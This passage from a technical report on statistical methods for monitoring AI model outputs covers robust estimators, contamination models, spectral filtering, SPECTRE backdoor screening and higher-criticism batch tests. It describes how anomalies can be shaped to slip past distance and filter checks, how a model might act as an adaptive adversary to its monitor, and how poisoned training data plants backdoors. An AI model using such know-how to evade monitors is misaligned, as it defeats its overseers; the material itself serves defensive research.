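The number of variables is a harder limit. If h is no larger than the number of variables, the covariance matrix of every subset of h observations has a determinant of zero, so the determinant can't be used to choose between subsets in the MCD. Hubert and colleagues recommend at least five observations per variable, though their example of 59 wines and 13 constituents falls slightly short. A monitor that uses 4,096 activation values from each output would need more than 20,000 reference outputs to meet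 this recommendation.

Random starts also become less reliable as the number of variables grows. If 20 percent of outputs are anomalies, a random start for ten variables has about a 9 percent chance of containing no anomalies. For 100 variables, the chance is less than one in a billion. FastMCD can sometimes recover from a start that contains anomalies. A later version, DetMCD, avoids the problem by replacing the random starts with six fixed ones, calculated by methods that limit the influence of extreme values.

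When variables outnumber outputs, an analyst can use the minimum regularized covariance determinant. It minimises the determinant of

ρT + (1 − ρ)C,

where C is the covariance matrix of the subset, T is a target matrix chosen in advance, and ρ is the weight on the target. The target might assume, for example, that all variables have the same variance and are uncorrelated. The combined matrix always has a usable determinant, and Hubert and colleagues report that the method performs well in simulations with 1,000 variables. But in directions where the subset contains no variation, the estimated spread comes entirely from the target. An output's distance in those directions then reflects the analyst's assumption and not anything the monitor has learned about normal outputs.

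### Isolation forests

The isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, can also reduce masking by using small random samples, typically of 256 outputs each. It repeatedly splits each sample by choosing a variable at random and cutting at a random point within that variable's range. Outputs far from the others tend to end up alone after few cuts, so the method gives a high anomaly score to outputs that need few cuts on average across many samples.

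This procedure can miss a large cluster of similar anomalies if the sample is too big. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs form a tight, distant cluster that two cuts separate from the rest. In a tree built from all 10,000, separating one member from the other 99 takes about eight more cuts, for a total of ten, compared with an average of about 18 for all outputs. An anomaly stands out much more clearly in a sample of 256, where the cluster has only two or three members and isolating one takes about three cuts, compared with an average of about ten.

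The fixed sample size addresses a weakness of the local outlier factor, which can miss a cluster with more than a certain number of members. The number of anomalies from a common fault grows with traffic, but their expected number in a sample of 256 stays the same as long as their share of the traffic does. If that share is 20 percent, the sample contains about 51 of them, and an anomaly needs about nine cuts to be isolated, almost as many as the average output needs.

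Random cuts also work poorly when an anomaly is unusual in only one of many variables. With 100 variables and at most eight successive cuts, on average fewer than 8 percent of an output's paths through the trees would use the relevant variable. An isolation forest therefore thins out clusters but may miss a fault in a single variable that measuring distance on that variable would reveal.

### Legitimate minorities

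Robust methods define normal by the majority, so they can flag harmless outputs that belong to a minority. Suppose 12 percent of a model's replies are in one language and the rest are in another. On the monitor's score, each group follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit, and the group averages are ten units apart. A three-standard-deviation rule based on the ordinary mean flags only about 8 percent of the minority replies, because the gap between the groups raises the overall standard deviation to 3.4 units. A rule based on the median and MAD resists this masking, so it gives the minority replies an average robust score of about 8 and flags nearly all of them, even though they are harmless.

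Even a much smaller group can overwhelm reviewers. If 2 percent of a million daily outputs are in a rarely used language and the monitor flags them all, it raises 20,000 false alarms. If there were also 1,000 real anomalies that day, fewer than one in 20 flagged outputs would be an anomaly. The overall false-alarm rate would look tolerable at about 2 percent, but the rate for users of that language would be 100 percent. Raising the threshold until the group passes would also let through any anomalies that score no higher than the group does.

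The operator cannot tell from the geometry of the scores alone whether such a group is legitimate. Iglewicz and Hoaglin point out that outliers sometimes reveal structure the analysis has ignored, as when a supposedly uniform daily sample combines a morning group and an afternoon group. They recommend recording outliers and looking for their causes. A reviewer who read a few dozen of the flagged replies would quickly notice that they shared a language, and the operator could then give that language its own standard.

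Separate standards need enough data in every group, which is difficult when each group needs at least five outputs per variable. They also concentrate contamination. If a fault affects 6,000 of the 10,000 replies in a rare language, the faulty replies are only 0.6 percent of a million outputs, and a robust fit to all the traffic would still treat them as a minority. But they are the majority in that language, so a robust fit to that group could count them as normal and flag the correct replies.

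## What changes when an adversary chooses the anomalies?

Robust methods work well against anomalies that happen to lie far from normal outputs. Someone who knows how a monitor works can choose anomalies that look ordinary one by one but together distort the monitor's standard for normal outputs. Guarantees for accidental contamination can then fail. For example, Bashari and colleagues argue that contaminated reference data reduce false alarms, but they assume that nobody has chosen the anomalies to defeat the detector. Statisticians therefore specify what an adversary can know and change before they prove that a method works.

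### Three models of contamination

The standard definitions, given in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023), differ in what the adversary sees before choosing the anomalies. In the table, n is the number of outputs and ε is the contamination rate.

| Model | What the adversary does |
|---|---|
| Huber's model | Chooses a fixed distribution of anomalies. Each output independently has a probability ε of coming from it |
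| Oblivious adversary | Chooses which εn outputs to replace, and with what, before seeing any normal outputs |
| Adaptive adversary | Sees all n normal outputs, then chooses which εn to replace and with what |

In all three models, the adversary may know how the detector works and how normal outputs are distributed. An oblivious adversary can also coordinate the anomalies, which Huber's model doesn't allow. An adaptive adversary can choose which normal outputs to remove, while an oblivious one can only remove them at random.

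Huber's model fits most accidental faults. A bug that garbles some replies does not respond to the monitor or to other users' traffic, so the garbled replies come from a fixed distribution. Huber's model also allows for the worst possible distribution, which an accident is unlikely to produce. If a fault produces bursts of related anomalies, the oblivious model fits better.

The oblivious model also fits most misuse. Users trying to get around a model's refusals can share prompts and study a published monitor, but they don't normally see other people's conversations. If they can see the reference set, for example because it is public, the adaptive model fits better.

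A model that chooses its outputs to avoid detection is harder to classify. It also produces the normal outputs, so it may know a lot about their distribution. But a copy that sees only its own conversation cannot adjust its output to the rest of the batch. It could if it had access to logs or could communicate with other copies. A designer who cannot rule out such access or communication should assume an adaptive adversary.

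### Anomalies that distance cannot reveal

Suppose a monitor records 10,000 independent features of each output, and each feature has a variance of 1 among normal outputs. Five percent of the outputs are anomalies, all at one point 100 units from the mean of the normal outputs. A normal output is also about 100 units from that mean, because its squared distance is the sum of 10,000 terms that average 1. Nearly all normal outputs are between 98 and 102 units away, so the anomalies are at a typical distance.

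A clean trusted set does not solve this problem. Even if it gives the monitor the exact mean and variances, the anomalies are still 100 units from the mean and the threshold for a 1 percent false-alarm rate is about 101.6, so the monitor flags none of them. This is not masking, because the monitor would also have missed any one of them alone.

The anomalies all lie in the same direction from the mean, unlike the normal outputs, which each lie in a different direction. Along any direction chosen in advance, a normal output is rarely more than three units from the mean, so a test along the anomalies' direction would catch them all. But a monitor that examines one output at a time cannot determine which direction to test.

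The anomalies have a large effect as a group. They move the overall mean by 5 percent of 100 units, or 5 units. Along their shared direction, the variance becomes

(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε) × 100² = 0.95 + 475,

or about 476. In every other direction it is 0.95.

Identical anomalies would be easy to find by comparing outputs with one another, because two copies are zero units apart while two normal outputs are about 141 units apart. But anomalies can instead share a shift of only 10 units and otherwise vary like normal outputs. Their average distance from the normal mean is about 100.5 units, and a distance test with a clean reference and a 1 percent false-alarm rate flags only about 5 percent of them. Two of these anomalies are also about 141 units apart, so comparing outputs with one another does not help. However, the variance along the shared shift is 5.75, which stands out in a large enough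 sample.

A simple robust estimate can do worse than the ordinary mean. If the original 100-unit shift consists of one unit in each of the 10,000 features, taking the median of each feature separately puts the centre about 6.6 units from the true one. Each median moves by only 0.066, but the errors add up. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that this error can grow with the square root of the number of features, even though the median has a high breakdown point. Another generalisation of the median, the Tukey median, avoids this growth by considering every direction, but it is too slow to compute when there are many features.

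### The spectral filter

Diakonikolas, Kane and four co-authors introduced a practical solution in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). Their spectral filter looks for directions in which the outputs vary too much. In its basic form, it assumes that normal outputs have a variance of 1 in every direction. It works as follows:

1. Remove any outputs that are obviously too far from the rest.
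2. Calculate the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining outputs.
3. Find the direction in which they vary most. Mathematically, this is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalue, and the eigenvalue is the variance in that direction.
4. If this variance is close to what clean data would have, stop and use the current mean.
5. Otherwise, measure how far each output lies from the mean along that direction. Remove some of the most distant outputs, using a rule that should remove more anomalies than normal outputs, and return to step 2.

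The filter works because anomalies cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance. If anomalies make up a share ε of the outputs, they must lie about δ/ε away on average in some direction to move the mean by δ in that direction. This adds about ε × (δ/ε)², or δ²/ε, to the variance. In the example, δ is 5 and ε is 0.05, so the estimate is 500, close to the actual increase of about 475.

If no direction has an unusually large variance, the remaining anomalies cannot have moved the mean far. The filter can then stop without identifying which of the remaining outputs are anomalies.

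One version of step 5 removes outputs at random, each with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean along the suspicious direction. In the example, the anomalies are 95 units from the contaminated mean in that direction, so their squared distance is 9,025. The average for normal outputs is 26. The filter removes every anomaly in the first round but only about 0.3 percent of normal outputs.

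Real cases are usually less clear-cut, so the filter has to remove some normal outputs. This does little harm if it removes, on average, at least as many anomalies as normal outputs, because the number of anomalies then limits how many outputs it is likely to remove in total. Another version of the filter looks for a cutoff that many more outputs exceed than clean data would allow. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, under this version's assumptions, fewer than a third of the outputs it removes are normal.

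For data with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the error in the filter's estimated mean is roughly proportional to ε√log(1/ε), regardless of the number of features. At 5 percent contamination (ε = 0.05), this expression is about 0.09, and the actual bound is a constant multiple of that. The guarantee holds even against an adaptive adversary. The number of outputs required is proportional to the number of features divided by ε², which is 4 million here before constants.

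The assumption of equal variances is a serious limitation for a monitor. Normal outputs may vary greatly in some directions because users write in different languages or about different topics, so the filter could remove legitimate but uncommon outputs. To prevent this, the operator must know how much normal outputs vary in each direction and rescale the features accordingly (whitening).

### Why an accurate mean does not guarantee detection

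Diakonikolas and Kane point out that estimating the mean requires finding only the anomalies that move it substantially, not every anomaly. This makes the estimation problem solvable, but it also makes the filter's guarantee too weak for monitoring.

Suppose the anomalies in the earlier example lie 100 units away in random directions instead of a shared one. Their effects on the mean would nearly cancel out, so 50,000 of them among a million outputs would typically move it by only about 0.02 units. No direction would have an unusual variance, so the filter would keep all the anomalies and still estimate the mean accurately. These features might contain no information that distinguishes the anomalies from normal outputs.

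The filter can also keep a group of anomalies that do share a direction. Suppose it stops when the largest variance is below 1.5. If 5 percent of the outputs share a shift of 3.2 units and otherwise vary normally, the variance along the shift is just under 1.5, so the filter removes nothing. The mean is wrong by only 0.16 units, but the filter has flagged none of the anomalies.

If each anomaly is a harmful action, the monitor needs to catch each one. An accurate average helps only by giving the monitor a less distorted standard for judging each output.

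### Quantum entropy scoring

The spectral filter examines one direction at a time, which is slow if the anomalies fall into many groups. With 10,000 features, it might need 10,000 rounds. A detector that used only the direction with the greatest variance could also miss every group in a different direction. A detector that measures overall distance covers all directions, but it misses groups like those in the earlier example.

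Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, combine the two approaches. Their score considers every direction but gives more weight to those with high variance. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the outputs, λ is its largest eigenvalue and μ is their mean, the score of an output x is

(x − μ)ᵀ U (x − μ), where U = exp(cΣ/λ) / trace[exp(cΣ/λ)].

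The matrix exponential gives each direction a weight according to its variance, and dividing by the trace makes the weights add up to 1. The setting c controls how much more weight high-variance directions get. When c is zero, every direction has the same weight, so the score is the ordinary squared distance divided by the number of features. As c grows, the weight on the direction with the greatest variance approaches 1.

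Dong and colleagues recommend setting c to 4. A direction with 80 percent of the greatest variance then gets about 45 percent of the top direction's weight, while one with 10 percent of the variance gets less than 3 percent. The score can therefore detect several groups of anomalies at once. It is named after quantum entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. The formula's weights maximise a combination of this entropy and the variance in the chosen directions.

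In the example with 10,000 features, the ordinary squared distance from the contaminated mean is 9,025 for an anomaly and about 10,025 for a typical normal output, so the anomalies look slightly more normal. Quantum entropy scoring with c set to 4 instead gives each anomaly a score about 43 times that of a typical normal output. This higher score depends on the other anomalies, which create the high variance that identifies the direction.

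Dong and colleagues tested the score on simulated data with 128 features, on numerical representations of words, and on small photographs with artificial dead pixels. In the word test, the normal data came from a Sherlock Holmes novel and the anomalies from Wikipedia articles. Over a wide range of settings, the score ranked anomalies better on average than scoring by overall distance or by the single direction of greatest variance. On the simulated data, its advantage over the single-direction method grew as the anomalies spread over more directions.

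These tests used some knowledge of what was normal. For the words and photographs, the researchers whitened the data using a separate clean sample, such as another passage from the novel. They also designed the experiments for anomalies that are hard to identify individually but distort averages as a group, and they note that other methods may work better in other cases.

### Finding poisoned training data with SPECTRE

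An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by adding poisoned examples to its training data. For example, they might change one pixel in pictures of trucks and label them as deer, so that the trained model calls any truck with that pixel a deer. Tran and colleagues proposed a defence in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records its activations for each example, and finds the direction in which the activations vary most. They then remove the examples farthest out in that direction and retrain the model.

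Tran's defence can fail because the direction in which images vary most may reflect ordinary differences between clean images, while the poisoned images stand out in a direction with little variance. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in each class. With 125 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on 63 percent of test images that contained the trigger. With 64 to 256 poisoned images, Tran's defence failed to remove the backdoor. It removed clean images instead and left the model more vulnerable than it would have been with no defence.

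Hayase and colleagues' method, SPECTRE, first reduces the activations to fewer directions. It then uses robust estimates of the mean and covariance matrix to whiten the data, so that clean examples vary about equally in every direction and poisoned ones stand out more. Finally, it calculates a version of the quantum entropy score and removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned examples. In the test above, it removed the backdoor completely for every number of poisoned images.

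Hayase and colleagues also compared three ways of scoring the whitened data. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after removal.

| Number of triggers | Poisoned images at the start | Left by overall distance | Left by quantum entropy score | Left by single direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| 2 | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| 3 | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

The quantum entropy score matched or beat the alternatives in all three cases. With two triggers, it found 220 of the 250 poisoned images, but the removal rule deletes about 375 images, so about 155 of those deleted were clean. Losing about 3 percent of the clean images in the class is a small loss when preparing training data. A monitor that flagged outputs in the same way would give reviewers about two false alarms for every three real anomalies it caught.

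Missed anomalies can also matter more in monitoring than in a training defence. The one-pixel attack had little effect with only about 64 poisoned images, so a training defence can succeed without finding every poisoned image. But if a monitor misses 30 harmful outputs, all 30 may do harm.

SPECTRE's performance also depends on how many dimensions of the activations it keeps. The activations had 4,096 dimensions, far too many for a reliable robust covariance estimate from about 5,000 images, so SPECTRE had to use fewer. Keeping too few can lose the direction that separates the poisoned images, while keeping too many can distort the robust estimates. Hayase and colleagues found that keeping even 60 could make SPECTRE fail completely, and they developed a procedure to choose the number automatically.

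These 2021 tests were on image classifiers. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) used SPECTRE to screen contributions to a model that many users train together over time. The paper proved, in a simplified setting, that this screening could prevent the model from learning a backdoor. Researchers have also tried quantum entropy scoring on language models.

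*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applied Tran's earlier defence to models of computer code and found that the usual settings were not the best, especially against newer attacks. Activations from one code model, CodeBERT, worked better for fixed and grammatical triggers, while those from another, CodeT5, worked better for adaptive ones. A defender who does not know the type of attack therefore cannot be sure of choosing the right settings. Attackers can sometimes evade these detectors. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), SPECTRE worked on some image collections but failed on others.

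### Does it help to hide the data from the adversary?

If an adversary cannot see the normal outputs, the contamination is oblivious rather than adaptive. Canonne and colleagues measured how much easier this makes a test of a whole data set. In their setting, normal outputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1 in each of d directions, and an adversary controls a share ε of all outputs. The test is used to determine whether the mean of the normal outputs is zero or at least a distance a from zero. A monitor could use such a test to check whether a model's ordinary behaviour has changed.

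The table gives the number of outputs the test needs in an example with 10,000 features, a shift of 0.1 and 2 percent contamination. The formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so the numbers are useful only for comparison.

| Contamination | Outputs needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | √d/a² | 10,000 |
| Oblivious | The largest of √d/a², dε³/a⁴ and m, where m is the smaller of d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/a^(8/3) and dε/a² | About 16,000 |
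| Adaptive | The larger of √d/a² and dε²/a⁴ | 40,000 |

The difference arises because two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular when there are many features. An oblivious adversary does not know the direction of the normal outputs' combined random error, so the anomalies are unlikely to point the same way. An adaptive adversary can point the anomalies in the direction of that error or against it, and so create or hide a change in the mean.

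This gap does not arise when the task is to estimate the mean instead of testing it. Estimating the mean to within an error of a requires a number of outputs proportional to d/a² against either adversary, which is a million in the example. Canonne and colleagues report that the same seems to be true of other estimation tasks, such as estimating the covariance matrix. Before their work, researchers generally believed that seeing the data gave an adversary no extra power in such problems.

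The advantage of secrecy may also disappear in practice. The test that needs only 16,000 outputs uses a filtering step too slow for large data sets. Canonne and colleagues found a fast test, but it needs about as many outputs as the adaptive case requires. They also gave strong evidence that no fast test can do much better, even in Huber's model. This evidence covers a broad class of fast algorithms but doesn't prove the limit for all of them.

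A more general result suggests that random subsampling can also limit an adaptive adversary's advantage. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved that a method that works against an oblivious adversary can also work against an adaptive one if it uses a random subsample of a much larger data set. The adversary sees the large data set but does not know which outputs will be sampled, so it cannot tailor the anomalies to them.

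The proof requires the larger data set to grow in proportion to n⁴, where n is the number of outputs the original method needs. A method that needs 1,000 outputs might therefore require a trillion or more. Blanc and Valiant also show that some increase is unavoidable. For example, suppose a distribution can produce up to a million different values and the adversary can only delete data. Estimating how many values the distribution can produce takes roughly 1,000 observations against an oblivious adversary but roughly a million against an adaptive one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

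*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) presents a problem that can be solved when an oblivious adversary adds data but not when an adaptive one does, however much data is available. This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's result, because the amount of data their result requires also depends on the number of possible values, which is infinite in this problem. Lechner and colleagues describe the problem as somewhat contrived, so it may not resemble anything a monitor has to do. Blanc and Valiant recommend random subsampling when the type of contamination is uncertain. An operator can do this easily by choosing the reference outputs at random after the model has produced them.

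### The limit at half contamination

Even a small amount of contamination leaves some uncertainty that more data cannot remove. With 5 percent contamination, anomalies can fill in the differences between two normal distributions whose means are 0.13 standard deviations apart, so that both produce exactly the same mixture. Even with unlimited data, an analyst could not tell which of the two distributions the non-anomalous outputs came from.

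When half the outputs are anomalous, the uncertainty has no limit. Suppose 10,000 outputs form two equal groups that are far apart, one normal and one anomalous. The data would be the same if the two labels were swapped. A method that uses only these data must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. When more than half the outputs are anomalous, as with the faulty replies in a rare language, a robust method treats the anomalies as normal.

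A trusted set of checked outputs can resolve this. If the set has 50 outputs and all of them resemble the first group, that group is probably normal, whatever its share of the traffic. This works only if the adversary did not influence which outputs went into the set or how people checked them.

A trusted set can also help a monitor find anomalies that look normal individually. The monitor can measure how much the trusted outputs vary in each direction, then look for directions where the current batch varies more. This requires checking many more outputs than choosing between two groups does. With 10,000 features, an ordinary covariance matrix needs more than 10,000 trusted outputs to give a usable variance in every direction.

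## When do several anomalies make one another easier to detect?

Several anomalies can be easier to detect together if a monitor tests them as a group against a baseline that excludes them. Suppose a user asks a model 25 questions, each about one harmless-looking step in making a weapon. Each reply gives little evidence of a problem when tested alone, but 25 such replies to the same account would be very unusual. They form a collective anomaly, a set of outputs that is abnormal as a set even if each output looks normal alone. A joint test can use the number of slightly odd outputs, their similarity, or both.

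### Thresholds that depend on the number of small p-values

Even a monitor that evaluates each output separately can use the number of anomalies to set its threshold. An output's p-value is the chance that a normal output would score at least as high. When the monitor checks many outputs, flagging every one with a p-value below 0.01 would produce too many false alarms, so it needs a stricter rule.

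The Bonferroni rule sets its p-value threshold by dividing the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of outputs. For a 10 percent chance and a million outputs, it flags outputs with p-values of 10⁻⁷ or less. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of anomalies, so they don't make one another easier or harder to detect.

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule, published in 1995, instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of normal outputs among those flagged. To keep this rate at or below q among m outputs, the monitor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no greater than qk/m. It then flags the k outputs with the smallest p-values. At most about qk normal outputs should fall below this threshold by chance, which is a share q of the k flagged.

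The threshold therefore loosens as more small p-values appear. For a million outputs and a false discovery rate of 10 percent, it works out as follows:

| Equally extreme anomalies | p-value each one needs | Equivalent z-score | Clean references needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 | 10 million |
| 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 | 1 million |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 | 10,000 |

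The last column applies to conformal p-values, which cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1) with n references. With 100,000 references, a monitor using this rule could never flag a lone anomaly, but it could flag 100 anomalies if each scored higher than every reference.

Conformal p-values that share a reference set depend on one another. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg rule works despite this dependence, because it tolerates p-values that tend to be too small or too large together. The false discovery rate is at most q times the share of normal outputs in the batch.

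However, the guarantee holds only on average over possible reference sets, and an operator usually has just one. In the example with 100 anomalies and 100,000 references, an average of about ten normal outputs in the million would also outscore every reference. In the worst tenth of reference sets, at least 23 would, and they would make up at least 19 percent of the flagged outputs.

Bates and colleagues therefore also constructed larger p-values. These are valid at every threshold for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90 percent. With 1,000 references, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. This adjustment would require about 4.6 times as many references as the table lists.

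Masking can return if the references are contaminated. Suppose that one of the 100,000 references is an anomaly more extreme than the 100 in the traffic. The smallest p-value those 100 can have is then 2 × 10⁻⁵, and at that level the rule flags outputs only if there are at least 200 of them. Only about 20 normal outputs are likely to score as high as the 100 anomalies, so the monitor would miss the whole group.

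Obvious anomalies can also loosen the threshold for normal outputs. If 10,000 of the million outputs have extremely small p-values, the threshold rises to about 0.0011, and the monitor also flags about 1,100 normal outputs. With no anomalies in the batch, the chance of any false alarm would be only 10 percent. The added false alarms are an example of swamping, although the rule is working as intended, since they make up just under 10 percent of the 11,100 flagged outputs. But they are concentrated among the less extreme flagged outputs. If the 10,000 obvious anomalies were harmless replies in a rare dialect, a reviewer who set those aside might find that nearly all the remaining flagged outputs were normal.

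### Higher criticism

Some anomalies are too faint for either rule to detect reliably. Suppose 1,000 of a million outputs come from a fault that raises their scores by two standard deviations on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule at 10 percent would flag a handful of them at most. But the fault slightly increases the number of moderately high scores, and a test of the whole batch can detect that increase.

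The statistician John Tukey suggested such a test in class notes from 1976. In his story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5 percent level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey called this second look at a body of tests "higher criticism". Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended it from a single significance level to a range of them. Their statistic is

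HC = max √n × (share of p-values at or below α − α) / √[α(1 − α)],

where n is the number of tests and the maximum is over values of α up to a limit, often one half. At each α, the expression measures how far the number of small p-values exceeds what chance would produce, in standard deviations. In Tukey's story it is −0.43.

For the million outputs in the example, the expected values at four cutoffs are:

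| Cutoff (z-score) | Normal outputs above it | Anomalies above it | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,727 | 500 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1,349 | 159 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 32 | 23 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The evidence is strongest at scores between 3 and 4, well above the anomalies' average of 2. Few anomalies score that high, but normal outputs become rare faster than anomalies do as scores rise. Donoho and Jin found that in very large data sets, the best cutoff for faint anomalies is twice their average shift.

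Random peaks make the maximum fairly high even in clean data, especially at the smallest p-values. If the smallest of n p-values is only a hundredth of 1/n, which happens in about 1 percent of clean data sets, it alone gives a value of about 10. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend ignoring p-values below 1/n. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), they simulated clean data with 125,000 tests and found that this lowers the critical value for a 1 percent false-alarm rate from 9.92 to 3.99. They also simulated the example above 100 times, and the values with and without anomalies were well separated. A test based on the largest score, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would detect the fault in only about 38 percent of such batches.

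### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin's 2004 paper also compares higher criticism with the best possible test. Let the share of anomalies be ε = n^(−β), with β between ½ and 1, and let each anomaly's score be shifted by √(2r log n) standard deviations. A larger β means rarer anomalies and a larger r means stronger ones. As n grows, detection becomes reliable if r is above

- β − ½, when β is at most ¾;
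- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is larger than ¾.

Below this boundary, no test can tell a contaminated batch from a clean one. Above it, the best test requires knowing ε and the size of the shift, but higher criticism succeeds throughout the same region without knowledge of either. For every β, a test based on the largest single score succeeds only if r is above (1 − √(1 − β))², which is stricter than the boundary when β is below ¾. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule has the same limit when used to test whether there are any anomalies at all.

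For a million outputs, the formulas translate into these minimum shifts, in standard deviations:

| Anomalies | β | Higher criticism | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 1,000 | Just above 0.5 | Near 0 | 1.54 |
| 251 | 0.6 | 1.66 | 1.93 |
| 63 | 0.7 | 2.35 | 2.38 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.59 | 3.59 |

Higher criticism therefore has a clear advantage only when there are hundreds of faint anomalies. With a few dozen or fewer, the evidence lies in the most extreme scores, so checking the largest score is enough.

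These limits describe what happens as n grows, so they are too optimistic for a real batch. With about 1,000 anomalies in a million outputs and a shift of 1.18 standard deviations, the fault is well inside the theoretical detectable region. But Donoho and Jin calculated an expected excess of only 1.64, while the maximum in clean data is typically about 2.29. Even with 100,000 anomalies in ten billion outputs and a slightly larger shift, the excess would be 2.29, still below the typical maximum of 2.50.

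### What higher criticism leaves unknown

A high value shows that a batch contains anomalies, but not which outputs they are. At a cutoff of 4 in the example, the monitor would have 55 outputs to review. About 23 of these would be anomalies, and the other 977 anomalies would remain in the traffic. An operator could still pause a new version of the model or look for something the high-scoring outputs have in common. Donoho and Jin's 2014 review also describes a version of the method that estimates the share of anomalies.

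*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) tests whether chosen subsets of a batch contain anomalies. In closed testing, an analyst concludes that a subset contains an anomaly only if the test rejects both that subset and every larger set that includes it. The method also gives a minimum number of anomalies. If an analyst picks 100 suspicious outputs and the largest group among them that could still be entirely normal has 60 members, at least 40 of the 100 are anomalies, although the analyst may not know which. The limit on the error rate holds even if the analyst chooses the 100 after seeing the data.

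All these batch tests depend on accurate p-values. In the example, the fault adds about 157 outputs to the roughly 1,350 that normally score above 3. With only 100,000 references, random variation in the reference set would typically change the number of normal outputs above the cutoff by about 116, more than three times the variation that higher criticism allows for, so the monitor could raise an alarm when there is no fault. To keep this error small, the monitor would need more references than the million outputs it is testing.

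Dependence between outputs is another problem. Donoho and Jin's review reports that higher criticism can perform poorly when the tests are strongly correlated, although a modified version can use correlations that the analyst knows. The theory is also strongest for a single score per output. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) notes that higher criticism reaches the best possible boundary in many one-dimensional problems, but that it is unclear whether it can be adapted to do so in several dimensions.

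### Pooling outputs by account, prompt or time

If related anomalies tend to come from the same source, a monitor can detect them much more easily by adding up their scores than by testing each one separately. Suppose an account has 25 independent outputs, each with a score shifted by one standard deviation. Testing them one at a time with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would catch about 9 percent of them. The sum of their scores is shifted by 25 standard deviations of a single score, but the standard deviation of the sum is only √25, or 5, times that of a single score, so the account as a whole has a z-score of 5.

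This assumes that normal outputs in the same account vary independently, but they often won't, because a person tends to ask about the same topics in the same style. If the scores have a correlation of 0.2, a fifth of their variance is common to the whole account, and averaging does not reduce it. The variance of the average is

0.2 + 0.8/25 = 0.232,

so its standard deviation is about 0.48 and the account's z-score is only about 2.1. With any number of outputs, it could not exceed 1/√0.2, or 2.24.

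A monitor that ignored the correlation would still report a z-score of 5, but it would also raise many false alarms. A threshold of 3 should flag about one normal account in 740, but it would actually flag about one in nine. To avoid this, the monitor can compare the account's average with the averages of clean accounts that have the same number of outputs, since these contain the same kind of correlation. It would then need 999 clean accounts, rather than 999 clean outputs, to reach a p-value of 0.001. It could also remove a known cause of the correlation by subtracting the average score for each topic. If that lowered the correlation to 0.05, the z-score would rise to about 3.4.

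Detection also depends on how outputs are grouped. If each of the same 25 anomalies came from a different account with 25 outputs, each account's z-score would rise by only 0.2, even if the outputs were independent. Grouping by prompt might put the anomalies back in one group if the users had copied the same prompt. An operator can try several groupings, but each adds tests and so requires a stricter threshold.

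An operator who does not know where a group of anomalies begins or ends can use a scan statistic, which is the most extreme result across many windows. Suppose a fault affects 100 consecutive outputs out of a million and shifts each by 0.7 standard deviations. If normal outputs are independent, the window containing exactly those 100 has a z-score of 7. A Bonferroni threshold for a million starting points and 20 window lengths is about 5.9 at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, so the scan would probably find the fault. If the same 100 anomalies were scattered across the million outputs, they would raise the z-score of the whole batch by only 0.07.

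Disease surveillance uses similar methods, because an outbreak often raises the number of cases in one or a few small areas. Donoho and Jin's review describes work by Neill and Lingwall that applies higher criticism to this problem. For each area, they compare the current count with T earlier counts and calculate a p-value of (d + 1)/(T + 1), where d is the number of earlier counts that were larger. A monitor could compare an account's daily count of flagged outputs with the account's earlier counts in the same way, but a year of daily counts cannot give a p-value below 1/366. An account used for misuse from the start would also have no normal history to compare with.

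### Combining dependent p-values

Pooling can start from p-values instead of scores. Fisher's method calculates −2 times the sum of their logarithms and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has twice as many degrees of freedom as there are p-values. It works well if many outputs are slightly unusual. Donoho and Jin proved in 2004 that it fails when anomalies are very rare and faint, because random variation in the normal outputs overwhelms the anomalies' small contribution to the sum.

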